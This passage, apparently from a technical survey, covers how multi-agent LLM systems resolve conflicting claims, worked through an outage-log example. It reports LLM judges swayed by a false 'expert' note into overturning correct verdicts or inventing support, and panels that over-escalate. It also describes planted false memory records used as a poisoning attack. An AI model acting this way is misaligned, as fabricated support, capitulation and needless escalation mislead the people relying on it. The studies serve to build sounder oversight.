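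C's mistake fits this format. C believed that the release went live at 16:02 UTC because entry 17 gives the time 16:02 and C had no sign that the entry used another time zone. In Doyle's terms, this belief holds only while "entry 17 gives 16:02" is in and "entry 17 uses another time zone" is out. C's claim that the release came after the first error depends on this belief, and its rejection of r depends on that claim. When a checker adds the fact that entry 17 has an offset of two hours, the first justification fails and the later claims go out too, so nobody has to review them one at a time.

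A claim that goes out has lost its support, but it isn't necessarily false. C's rejection of r goes out when the timestamp is corrected, but r comes in for C only because p and q together now justify it. B's rejection of r rests on B's reading of the trace, so it stays in.

Doyle's system also rejects circular support. This is useful with LLM agents because an agent that suspects the release early on may read entry 23 as pointing to new code, then cite that entry as proof against the release. When the two claims are written out as justifications, each depends on the other, so the system would accept neither without other support.

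Doyle's version allows only one consistent set of beliefs at a time. If it met a contradiction over q, it would pick an assumption to give up, and A's or B's reading would disappear from view. De Kleer's version keeps rival sets side by side. It labels each claim with the smallest sets of assumptions under which the claim holds. The outage needs four assumptions:

- U: the time in entry 17 has an offset to subtract.
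- L: the time in entry 17 is already UTC.
- N: the trace comes from the new, rewritten function.
- O: the trace comes from an old function.

| Claim | Holds under, before the check | Holds under, after the check |
|---|---|---|
| p | U | everything |
| not p | L | nothing |
| q | N | N |
| not q | O | O |
| r | U and N together | N |
| not r | L, or O | O |

The system also records that U and L can't both be true, nor can N and O. De Kleer calls such a set of assumptions a "nogood". The check on entry 17 makes L a nogood by itself and establishes U as a fact, and the program then updates every label. The only remaining dispute is in the last two rows, where the release is to blame under N but not under O. A contradiction in this system blocks only the conclusions that depend on both sides of it, so work on everything else can continue.

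De Kleer came to this design partly through programs that diagnose faulty circuits. In those programs, the assumptions are that each component works, and a wrong prediction shows that at least one of the assumptions behind it is false. The design's drawback is that n assumptions allow up to 2<sup>n</sup> combinations. Storing only the smallest sets helps but doesn't remove the problem.

Some recent agent systems also record dependencies. *SEPM* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps a graph of which steps in a team's task depend on which others. When agents report conflicting evidence about a fact, a manager agent settles the conflict and sends the correction to the affected agents. Scores fell by 8 to 17 percentage points on three sets of tasks when the researchers replaced the graphs in the system's memory with text. Those were household, web and office tasks, and the graphs also guided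 planning, so the drop is weak evidence of how much the corrections contributed.

A truth maintenance system does not check whether the inferences it records are valid. De Kleer says explicitly that it treats statements as symbols without content. The system would record C's step from "16:02" to "16:02 UTC" just as it would record A's correct conversion, and it becomes useful only after something else has found the bad step.

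### Arguments that attack one another

Sometimes the agents' reasons conflict directly, and it isn't obvious which to accept. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, represents such a dispute as a list of arguments and a list of which argument attacks which. The cautious way to evaluate them is to accept every argument that no argument attacks, reject whatever those arguments attack, accept any argument that has no attackers left, and repeat until nothing changes. The accepted arguments form the "grounded extension".

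Take three arguments about p:

- x: The release was live before the first error.
- y: The release went live at 16:02, long after the first error.
- z: The time 16:02 in entry 17 is two hours ahead of UTC.

Here x and y attack each other, and z attacks y. Nothing attacks z, so the procedure accepts z and rejects y. Since y was the only attacker of x, the procedure then accepts x too. Without z, the procedure would have accepted neither x nor y.

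The dispute over q stays in that second condition. A argues that the trace points to the rewritten function, and B argues that it points to an old one. These two arguments attack each other, and no third argument attacks either. Dung's standard example is Richard Nixon, who was presumably not a pacifist because he was a Republican, but presumably was one because he was a Quaker. A cautious reasoner accepts neither argument. Dung also defines a bolder option, the "preferred extension", a largest possible set of arguments that can defend itself against every attack. The Nixon case has two preferred extensions, one for each side, and so does the dispute over q.

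Dung's method doesn't count how many agents make an argument. If ten agents copied C's reading of the timestamp, z would defeat all ten, so correlated errors do less damage than in a vote. But the method also doesn't check whether an argument is true, and it accepts any argument that nobody answers. If C replied that the deployment tool had recorded the wrong offset that day, and nobody answered, the method would reject z and accept neither x nor y, even if the log contained no sign of a wrong offset. Someone still has to check each argument against the log entries before adding it to the list.

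### Auditing where the reasoning splits

LLM agents seldom write their reasons as neat justifications, so a system has to find where they disagree in running text. AgentAuditor, the method in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, splits each agent's reasoning into steps and adds them to a tree. If a step closely resembles one already at that point in the tree, AgentAuditor merges the two. Otherwise, the step starts a new branch. Agents that reason alike share a path, and each fork marks a point where their reasoning differs.

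When the agents' reasoning splits into branches, an LLM called the auditor reads the shared reasoning so far and the next few steps on each branch. It picks the branch that does better on facts, logic and the conditions of the question. If the auditor is unsure, the system follows several branches and compares them in full at the end. In one example, some agents had added cheese and pepperoni slices together although the two kinds of pizza came in different sizes. The auditor dropped that branch at the faulty sum.

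The researchers tested AgentAuditor on mathematics and general-knowledge questions with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of three to eight billion parameters. After one common form of debate, a majority vote was right on 56.3% of questions, a judge that read every agent's full reasoning on 58.1%, and AgentAuditor on 59.9%. Across five ways of organizing the agents, AgentAuditor beat the vote by 2.7 to 3.6 points and the judge by 1.5 to 2.2. It used 973 tokens per question, compared with 1,762 for the judge, because it read only the text around the forks.

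Voting can never recover an answer that only a minority holds. On competition problems where only a minority had the right answer, AgentAuditor chose it 82% of the time and the judge 73%. But AgentAuditor also overturned about 8% of correct majorities on the same test, and about 3% on easier word problems. Its gains were smaller with better models. On the word problems, it added 3.3 to 4.1 points with a small Llama model but only 0.4 to 0.7 with a Qwen model that already scored about 93% by voting. Current frontier models would probably gain little on questions this easy.

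On the outage log, the tree might miss the fork that matters, because a program that merges similar steps could treat "The release went live at 16:02 UTC" and "The release went live at 14:02 UTC" as the same step. The auditor in these tests only compared pieces of text, without running code or looking anything up. For p, comparing two timestamps in code takes less compute and is more reliable.

### Ranking the evidence

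Other systems settle a conflict by comparing the evidence for each claim. *LatticeMind* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives every claim in the shared memory a status (proposed, confirmed, contested or superseded), so the losing claim stays on record. The version that tracks the state of a software project scores each claim by its type of evidence: 60 points for a code change, 40 for an observation of the running system, 12 for a person's note and 4 for an outdated observation. A link to a recorded code commit adds 40 points. The higher score wins, and the newer claim wins a tie. The system calls an LLM only if these rules don't settle the conflict.

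The main test used a simpler version on 75 questions from ConflictBank, where sources contradict one another. Three agents read one source each, a program flagged contradictions, and an LLM reconciled them using clues in the text about the type of source. This method got 97% right. With the same model, Qwen3-Max, majority vote got 61%, a judge got 60% and debate got 45%. A single agent that read all three sources got 63%, so seeing all the evidence was not enough by itself.

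Much of this success probably came from the type of source being a good guide to the truth in that test. When Zhou and colleagues replayed the history of a real software project with misleading notes mixed in, a one-pass LLM summary scored 0.61 and their structured memory scored 0.51. They also trained a model to do the separate jobs. On parts of the project's history held out of training, the model compared conflicting claims and updated the memory without error, but it scored only 0.30 out of 1 at turning raw notes into claims. C made this type of mistake when it turned entry 17 into a claim, before there was anything to rank.

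Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, leave the LLM out of the decision altogether. Their resolver gives each claim the score

$$\Psi = \frac{R + E + T}{3}$$

where R is recency, which halves every 24 hours by default, and T is the agent's record of being right in that subject. E depends on the type of evidence, for example 0.90 for a database record, 0.85 for a tool's output and 0.30 for an agent's bare word, multiplied by how relevant the evidence is. The resolver stores the confidence that an agent states but never uses it, since an agent can state any number it likes. If two scores are less than 0.05 apart, the existing claim stays active and the new one waits beside it as a pending alternative.

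The resolver makes fewer bad replacements than a rule that lets the last write win, but it leaves many more conflicts undecided:

| | Last write wins | Resolver |
|---|---|---|
| Web questions: conflicts decided | 89.5% | 20.6% |
| Web questions: wrong claim chosen over an available right one | 12.2% | 3.9% |
| Synthetic memories: conflicts decided | 96.6% | 57.7% |
| Synthetic memories: wrong claim chosen over an available right one | 23.3% | 12.7% |

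The error rates are shares of the decided cases only. Over all the synthetic cases, the resolver was right 39.9% of the time and the cruder last-write rule 56.8%, so a system that must always answer would do better with the last-write rule.

The resolver gives A's and C's claims about p the same evidence score, 0.85, because both cite entry 17, a tool's output. If the agents have equal records and reported within minutes of each other, their total scores are practically the same and the resolver keeps both claims. Keeping both is reasonable for A and B's dispute over q, but it leaves p open when one subtraction would settle it. A ranking by source can't separate agents that cite the same entry. The same problem appeared in the larger test on web questions, where recency and track record were held equal and the evidence score separated the claims in only about a fifth of cases.

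Giving newer reports more weight can be worse than ignoring their age. With the default settings, a report that is a little under six hours newer gains 0.05 from its age alone. If C reread the log that evening and repeated its mistake, its claim would replace A's, even though the log entry they both cite hadn't changed. The designer can set the weight of recency to zero for disputes about a fixed log.

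"Deterministic" also needs a qualification. When Jlassi and colleagues replayed claims one after another, they got the same final state every time. When the claims arrived together, the final state matched in 30% of runs on one workload and in none on two others, because a different claim could end up as the active one. Using a log to put the claims in a single order before processing them avoids this.

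### The adjudicator's own biases

A program can compare timestamps, but many disputes need a model to judge them. A model with access to the evidence can still be biased. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) had four LLMs judge whether an agent had completed its task. The judges could read the full record of the agent's work, run code and query databases. The researchers then repeated each judgment, adding one sentence that falsely told the judge a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. This overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the set of tasks. In one case the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved as required, but still failed the agent.

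In 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful changes, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. In other cases a judge invented support for the note or stopped at the first sign that agreed with it. The Claude judges deferred more often after longer investigations, but the correlation was weak, and hard cases probably take longer anyway.

Notes asserting a fault swayed the judge much more than notes asking it to check for one, and "definitely" swayed it more than "might". A checker for the outage log should therefore be asked "Which came first, the event in entry 14 or the one in entry 17?" rather than told that A has caught C in a mistake. Simple countermeasures reduced the harmful changes, but they also made judges reject notes that would have corrected their mistakes.

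A judge may also follow the majority and so repeat the errors of a vote. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* warns that ordinary LLMs side with the larger group even when it is wrong. Its remedy was to train the auditor on past cases where a minority was right and the majority wrong, which added 1 to 2.4 points over a standard form of training. The auditor still sees how many agents took each branch, as a hint, though leaving the count out would be simpler.

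There are other reasons to hide from the judge who made each claim. *The Formalism Trap* (2026) finds that the appearance of consensus in a transcript is enough to sway LLM evaluators. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models conformed more to a majority from their own group and less to one from another group, and a majority with credentials had more influence. Step-by-step reasoning weakened most of the group effects. The log can record where every claim came from while the judge sees only the claims and the log entries.

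Designers who need many cheap judgments may use typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared eight of them with seven LLM judges. The decision models cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 LLMs and were more consistent. But all eight changed verdicts when two answers were swapped, which the 2026 LLMs hardly did, and several favored an answer when told that most people preferred it. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

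Most of the other cues mainly changed verdicts that the decision model was unsure of. A biased checker is therefore more dangerous on q than on p. Asking a second time with the two branches swapped, and treating a changed verdict as no verdict, protects against order effects and takes only one extra query.

### What a citation leaves unchecked

C's report would pass a simple citation check, because entries 14 and 17 exist, C quoted them accurately, and both bear on p. But they don't support the claim. To catch this, the checker has to repeat the step from the entries to the claim, so the agents must record that step as well as the entry numbers. They may leave some steps out, as the analysts whose code Balaji and colleagues searched sometimes did. Invented evidence is easier to catch, because a program can compare each quotation with an entry that nobody can edit.

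Checking only the cited entries can also miss evidence that changes the answer. Suppose entry 31 recorded that the deployment tool's clock was running ten minutes slow. The release would then have gone live at 14:12, after the first error. If no agent cited entry 31, a checker who read only entries 14 and 17 would wrongly confirm p. A careful checker therefore also searches the rest of the log for entries about the same machine or the same few minutes.

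A check triggered by disagreement also never runs when all the agents make the same mistake. If A and B had overlooked the offset too, all three agents would have rejected p and nobody would have opened entry 17. Unanimous errors are common enough to matter, as Kohli's results with nine judges showed. Comparing two timestamps in code takes almost no compute, so a system can do it for every claim about the order of events, disputed or not.

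## Keeping a disagreement open until an action depends on it

After the check on entry 17, A and B still disagree about q, and they can't settle it from the log. The shared state has to hold some value for q, but that value can be "open" instead of "accepted" or "rejected". The system can leave q open until a decision depends on the answer.

### "Unknown" and "conflicting" as values

Shan and colleagues built a system that works this way. Each agent fills in the same form about the evidence, choosing from a fixed list of values for each field. Every list includes "unknown", for when the evidence doesn't address the field, and "conflicting", for when it supports more than one value. An agent that finds nothing about q can report "unknown" instead of guessing or leaving a blank that a later program might treat as "no".

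"Unknown" and "conflicting" both leave every ordinary value possible, so they have the same effect on the decision. But "unknown" is a reason to gather new evidence, while "conflicting" is a reason to compare the agents' readings first, in case one of them made a mistake like C's.

### From reports to an action

The procedure for a single case is short:

1. Each agent reads the evidence and fills in the form.
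2. The system appends the completed forms to its log, along with the name of the agent that filled in each one.
3. A merge rule turns the forms into a single state.
4. The system stores that state if the program writing it has permission. Only one role may write to the shared evidence, and an attempt by any other role changes nothing.
5. A program called the gate lists the unresolved fields, those marked "unknown" or "conflicting".
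6. The gate lists every completion of the state. A completion replaces each unresolved field with an ordinary value and leaves the other fields alone.
7. The gate applies the system's policy, which gives an action for every complete state, to each completion.
8. If every completion leads to the same action, the gate authorizes it. Otherwise the gate abstains, which means that it withholds a decision because the shared state doesn't settle it. The log records the verdict either way.

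For a state s with fields f and a policy π, steps 6 and 7 are

$$C(s) = \{x : x_f = s_f \text{ for every resolved field } f\}, \qquad \text{Act}(s) = \{\pi(x) : x \in C(s)\}$$

and the gate authorizes an action when Act(s) has exactly one member.

In the outage example, the fields are p and q, and the policy is to withdraw the release if both hold and otherwise to look elsewhere for the cause. A program works out r from p and q. If r were a separate field, the completions would include impossible combinations, such as p and q accepted and r rejected. (A merging operator that returns several scenarios, all obeying the rule, could supply the completions directly.)

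| Shared state | Completions | Possible actions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| p conflicting, q conflicting | 4 | withdraw, look elsewhere | abstain |
| p accepted, q conflicting | 2 | withdraw, look elsewhere | abstain |
| p conflicting, q rejected | 2 | look elsewhere | look elsewhere |

The first row shows the state before the check on entry 17, and the second shows the state after it. In the third row, the agents could disagree about the timestamp indefinitely without delaying anything, because the release did not cause the problem either way.

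The policy has to be explicit. In Shan's earlier test, the LLM had not seen the written policy and chose the right action only 24.2% of the time. When the researchers put the whole policy in its prompt, it was right in all 120 runs.

Running the gate as a program also helps, because agents are poor at holding back on their own. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differed in one detail, which meant the agent should act in one and hold back in the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the 17 models did so in fewer than half. Some agents cancelled a flight before finding out that they couldn't rebook it. The test did not include the GPT-6 models.

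### Why keeping more disagreement never authorizes more

If the true state is among the completions, any action the gate authorizes is the one the policy would choose with full information. If two completions call for different actions, no rule can guarantee the right choice between them.

Shan and colleagues use this to compare merge rules before running them. If rule 2 leaves every completion that rule 1 leaves, for any set of reports, then rule 2 keeps at least as much disagreement as rule 1. They prove that, in this case, the gate authorizes after rule 1 any action it authorizes after rule 2.

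To prove this, let C₁ and C₂ be the sets of completions that rules 1 and 2 leave, and suppose the gate authorizes action a after rule 2. Then every completion in C₂ leads to a. Since C₁ is a subset of C₂, every completion in C₁ also leads to a. C₁ contains at least one completion, so the gate authorizes a after rule 1 too.

Shan and colleagues favor a rule they call governed preservation, which keeps a value only if all the agents gave it and writes "conflicting" otherwise. The other rules they tested also keep unanimous values, so by the theorem preservation authorizes the fewest actions. The other rules would also authorize any action that it does, whether right or wrong.

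The theorem doesn't protect against errors that all the agents share. If all three had misread entry 17, the gate would have authorized looking elsewhere.

### Thirty-six security cases

To measure the difference, the researchers recorded the forms that three models (from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi families) filled in for 36 software vulnerabilities, then replayed the same forms through different merge rules. Twelve cases had complete evidence. In another 12, the researchers made the evidence on one field missing or contradictory, but that field didn't affect the action. In the last 12, the field did affect the action, so the right verdict was to abstain.

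| Merge rule | Wrong authorizations (of 12) | Answerable cases decided (of 24) | Correct verdicts (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve disagreement | 0 | 71% | 29 |
| Majority vote on each field | 1 | 83% | 30 |
| Use one model's form | 3 | 79% | 27 |
| Last write wins | 2 to 4 | 79% to 92% | 27 to 29 |
| A value overrides "unknown" | 6 | 88% | 26 |

The majority rule acted in four cases where preservation did not. Two of those actions were right, and one was wrong in an answerable case. The fourth came in the disputed attack case, where the system should have abstained but two "confirmed" votes beat one "unknown".

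Under last write wins, the last form to arrive replaces the earlier ones entirely. Seven of the 12 unanswerable cases led to a wrong authorization under at least one of the six possible arrival orders, but none did under all six, so a test that used only one order could miss the problem.

The rule in the bottom row made the most wrong authorizations, even though it doesn't depend on arrival order. It records "conflicting" if two agents give different ordinary values, but if one agent gives a value and the others report "unknown", it records the value. One agent's guess therefore overrides two correct reports of "unknown".

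The evidence for preservation over majority voting is weak. The two methods differ by one wrong authorization in 12 (p = 1.0) and three answered cases in 24 (p ≈ 0.25), and neither difference is statistically significant. All the results come from one set of recorded forms, and 24 of the 36 cases are synthetic variants. The researchers derived the right verdicts from the same policy that the gate runs, so the test can't show whether abstaining would have been the better choice in a real security team. The case against the rule in the bottom row is stronger because it also follows from how that rule works.

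### Overwriting without noticing

The typical failure of last write wins is a lost update. *Semantic Conflict Model for Collaborative Data Structures* (2026) explains that a newer write can replace a value that no program has read. In *S-Bus* (2026), four agents wrote to the same item of shared state at the same time, and silent overwrites occurred in all 20 trials. An append-only log still holds the lost reports, but a program that reads only the current state will not see them.

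Later readers can lose the true record when a shared memory returns only its top choice. In the debate experiment in *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (Khan, Khalid and colleagues, 2026), the researchers planted false records in the agents' shared memory and dated each one 30 days after the true record it contradicted, so a memory that prefers the newest record would return the false one. Returning all the conflicting records with their sources, instead of only the top choice, raised the F1 score from 0.116 to 0.456 and cut successful attacks by about two thirds.

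That gain of 0.340 depends on the agents seeing the conflict. In the first test, the memory considered at most 40 records per question. It found both sides of the planted conflict in only 12 of 51 cases, and the gain was 0.084. The researchers then raised the limit to 200. All the tests used one model. Letting the agents read the entire conversation was still more accurate, at about 13 times the cost.

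Khan and colleagues also tried a filter that rejected suspicious records as they arrived. It lowered the score by 0.075, because the false records mentioned only people and things already in the memory and so looked trustworthy. The filter rejected 3 of the false records but marked 123 existing records as out of date.

### Agreement for different reasons

Agents can also agree on an answer while disagreeing about the reasons for it. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) gives the example of three agents that all recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat but explain its effect by mutually exclusive mechanisms. The answer is right, but at least two of the agents have reasoned wrongly, and a vote on the answer would record complete agreement.

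To measure this, Wang and Yang split each agent's reasoning into steps and compared the steps of agents that had given the same answer. On 499 open-ended medical questions, one round of debate cut contradictions between the agents' steps from 14.4% to 5.4%. But the steps became less similar in meaning (from 0.801 to 0.769 on a scale where 1 is identical), and the accuracy of the group's answer didn't change. The agents had dropped the statements that clashed without coming to share an explanation. The fall in contradictions is uncertain because Wang and Yang had to leave out the 14% of questions that had no majority answer after the debate. The fall in similarity held up when they allowed for this, though it was negligible on multiple-choice questions.

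Agreement for different reasons can be a good sign. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, had five agents with different perspectives judge whether to remove each of 600 online comments. Human raters disagreed least about the comments on which the agents agreed for different reasons. Wawer and Chudziak treat such agreement as evidence of robustness, and suggest that the system act on it but keep all the explanations.

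The two views are consistent if what matters is whether the reasons are compatible. Two arguments that could both be sound support a conclusion better than one does, but the explanations of atropine undermine one another. B and C also cleared the release for incompatible reasons, each thinking the other's was false, so their agreement on r was weak evidence.

### Finding the observation that decides q

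Now that p is settled, whether to withdraw the release depends only on q. The gate abstains, and the system appends that verdict as entry 45, with q listed as the open field. The next step is to get an observation that isn't in the log.

More traces like entry 23 would not help, so the system needs a test whose result would differ between the two remaining completions and whose meaning both agents accept. It could send the failing request to a copy of the service that runs the previous release. If the copy handles the request without error, the changed code is at fault, and if it fails in the same way, the old code is. Before running the test, the system should ask A and B to record what each result would mean. If they disagree about that too, it should choose another test.

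If the copy handles the request without error, the system appends the result as entry 46, q becomes "accepted", and the gate authorizes withdrawing the release. But if the error is intermittent, one clean run is weak evidence, and the system may have to repeat the test many times before q can change.

For some questions, no observation will help, and a person has to decide. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, suggest looking at how the agents disagree. If they reason differently and reach different conclusions, the system should seek more context. If they reason alike but still disagree, they may be weighing the same considerations differently, and the system should ask a person. Wawer and Chudziak tested these patterns on another 1,000 comments. Given one comment that people disagreed about strongly and one that they didn't, their method ranked the first higher 72%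 of the time, compared with 66% for a method that looked only at how evenly the agents' votes split. A and B reason alike about q, but q is a question of fact, so a test is a better next step than a person's opinion.

### What it costs to wait

Keeping disagreements open lets a single careless agent reopen any claim. Suppose each agent misreads a clear claim 5% of the time, independently of the others. Three agents will then fail to agree on it about 14% of the time, and ten agents about 40% of the time. Under these assumptions, adding agents makes a majority vote more reliable, but it also leaves more clear claims in dispute. Checking timestamps and other mechanical claims with code first removes many of these false disagreements.

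Agents whose job is to look for trouble raise even more. In *DiscernBench* (2026), Sheshanarayana and Magar gave eight models 2,400 requests in settings such as aviation and emergency management. The models had to comply, refuse or escalate the decision to a higher authority. Single agents escalated 3.8% of the requests they should have settled themselves. Panels of three specialists, with another agent making the final decision, escalated 28.3% of them and were less accurate overall (55.5% against 59.1%). With several models, one specialist's recommendation often overrode the other two. Each specialist looked for a different kind of risk, so a panel with more balanced roles might escalate less.

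Escalation can also tire the people who receive it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers who get repeated requests for approval may start to approve by reflex, so sending them many trivial disputes could lead them to approve an important one without checking it. There is some evidence of this among programmers who review code written by AI agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that, among reviewers whose approval rate changed noticeably over time, 65% came to approve more often and 35% less often. The reviewers' comments suggest declining scrutiny more than growing trust. The paper recommends rotating reviewers and having someone else inspect long runs of approvals.

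### When to decide anyway

The gate does not weigh completions by how likely they are. It abstains even on a field that is 99% certain if the remaining 1% would change the action.

In *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), three models debate a multiple-choice question, and a program averages their probabilities for each option. The program uses questions with known answers to set a cutoff that the correct option clears about 95% of the time. On a new question, it keeps every option above the cutoff. If one option remains, the system acts on it, and if several remain, it sends them to a person. The 95% figure holds on average for new questions of the same kind, but not for every subject or for the cases on which the system acts.

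This method can catch some unanimous errors, which preservation can't. After the debate, the models agreed on a wrong answer to 586 of 4,158 questions. The program held back on 81.9% of these, and on 31.9% of the questions where the models agreed on the right answer. When the system could stop as soon as a single option remained, it still sent 93.8% of law questions to people, but under 2% of mathematics questions. A much simpler rule, to act only if the top option had a probability of at least 0.95, did about as well, catching 79.4% of the unanimous errors and holding back on 26.8% of the right answers.

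How much hesitation is worthwhile depends on what each kind of error costs. Jlassi and colleagues suggest choosing the settings of their resolver to minimize

$$c_{\text{wrong}}\,P_{\text{wrong}} + c_{\text{open}}\,P_{\text{open}}$$

where the P's are how often the system replaces a right claim with a wrong one and how often it leaves a conflict open, and the c's are the costs of each. On their synthetic memories, last write wins made 777 wrong replacements and the resolver made 254, but the resolver left 1,342 more conflicts open. The resolver is therefore the better choice if a wrong replacement costs more than about 2.6 times as much as an open conflict. On their web questions, the break-even ratio was about 6.8. Jlassi and colleagues expect a medical record to justify a high ratio and urgent advice a lower one.

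In the outage example, q has a pooled probability of 0.53, so withdrawing the release at once saves about 22 minutes of downtime on average. If the system first runs a test that takes d minutes and settles q, it withdraws the release only if the release is to blame. Withdrawal then saves an hour minus the ten minutes it takes and the d minutes of waiting, so the average saving is 0.53 × (50 − d) minutes. The test is worth running if it takes less than about nine minutes. If it would take half an hour, the system should withdraw the release immediately, even though the gate would abstain.

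Those figures assume that withdrawal causes only ten minutes of downtime. If it also lost the afternoon's orders, which one agent counted as another 45 minutes of downtime, withdrawing at once would lose about 23 minutes on average. Even a test that proved that the release caused the problem would save at most five minutes, so the system should leave the release running and use its time to find a repair that keeps the orders.
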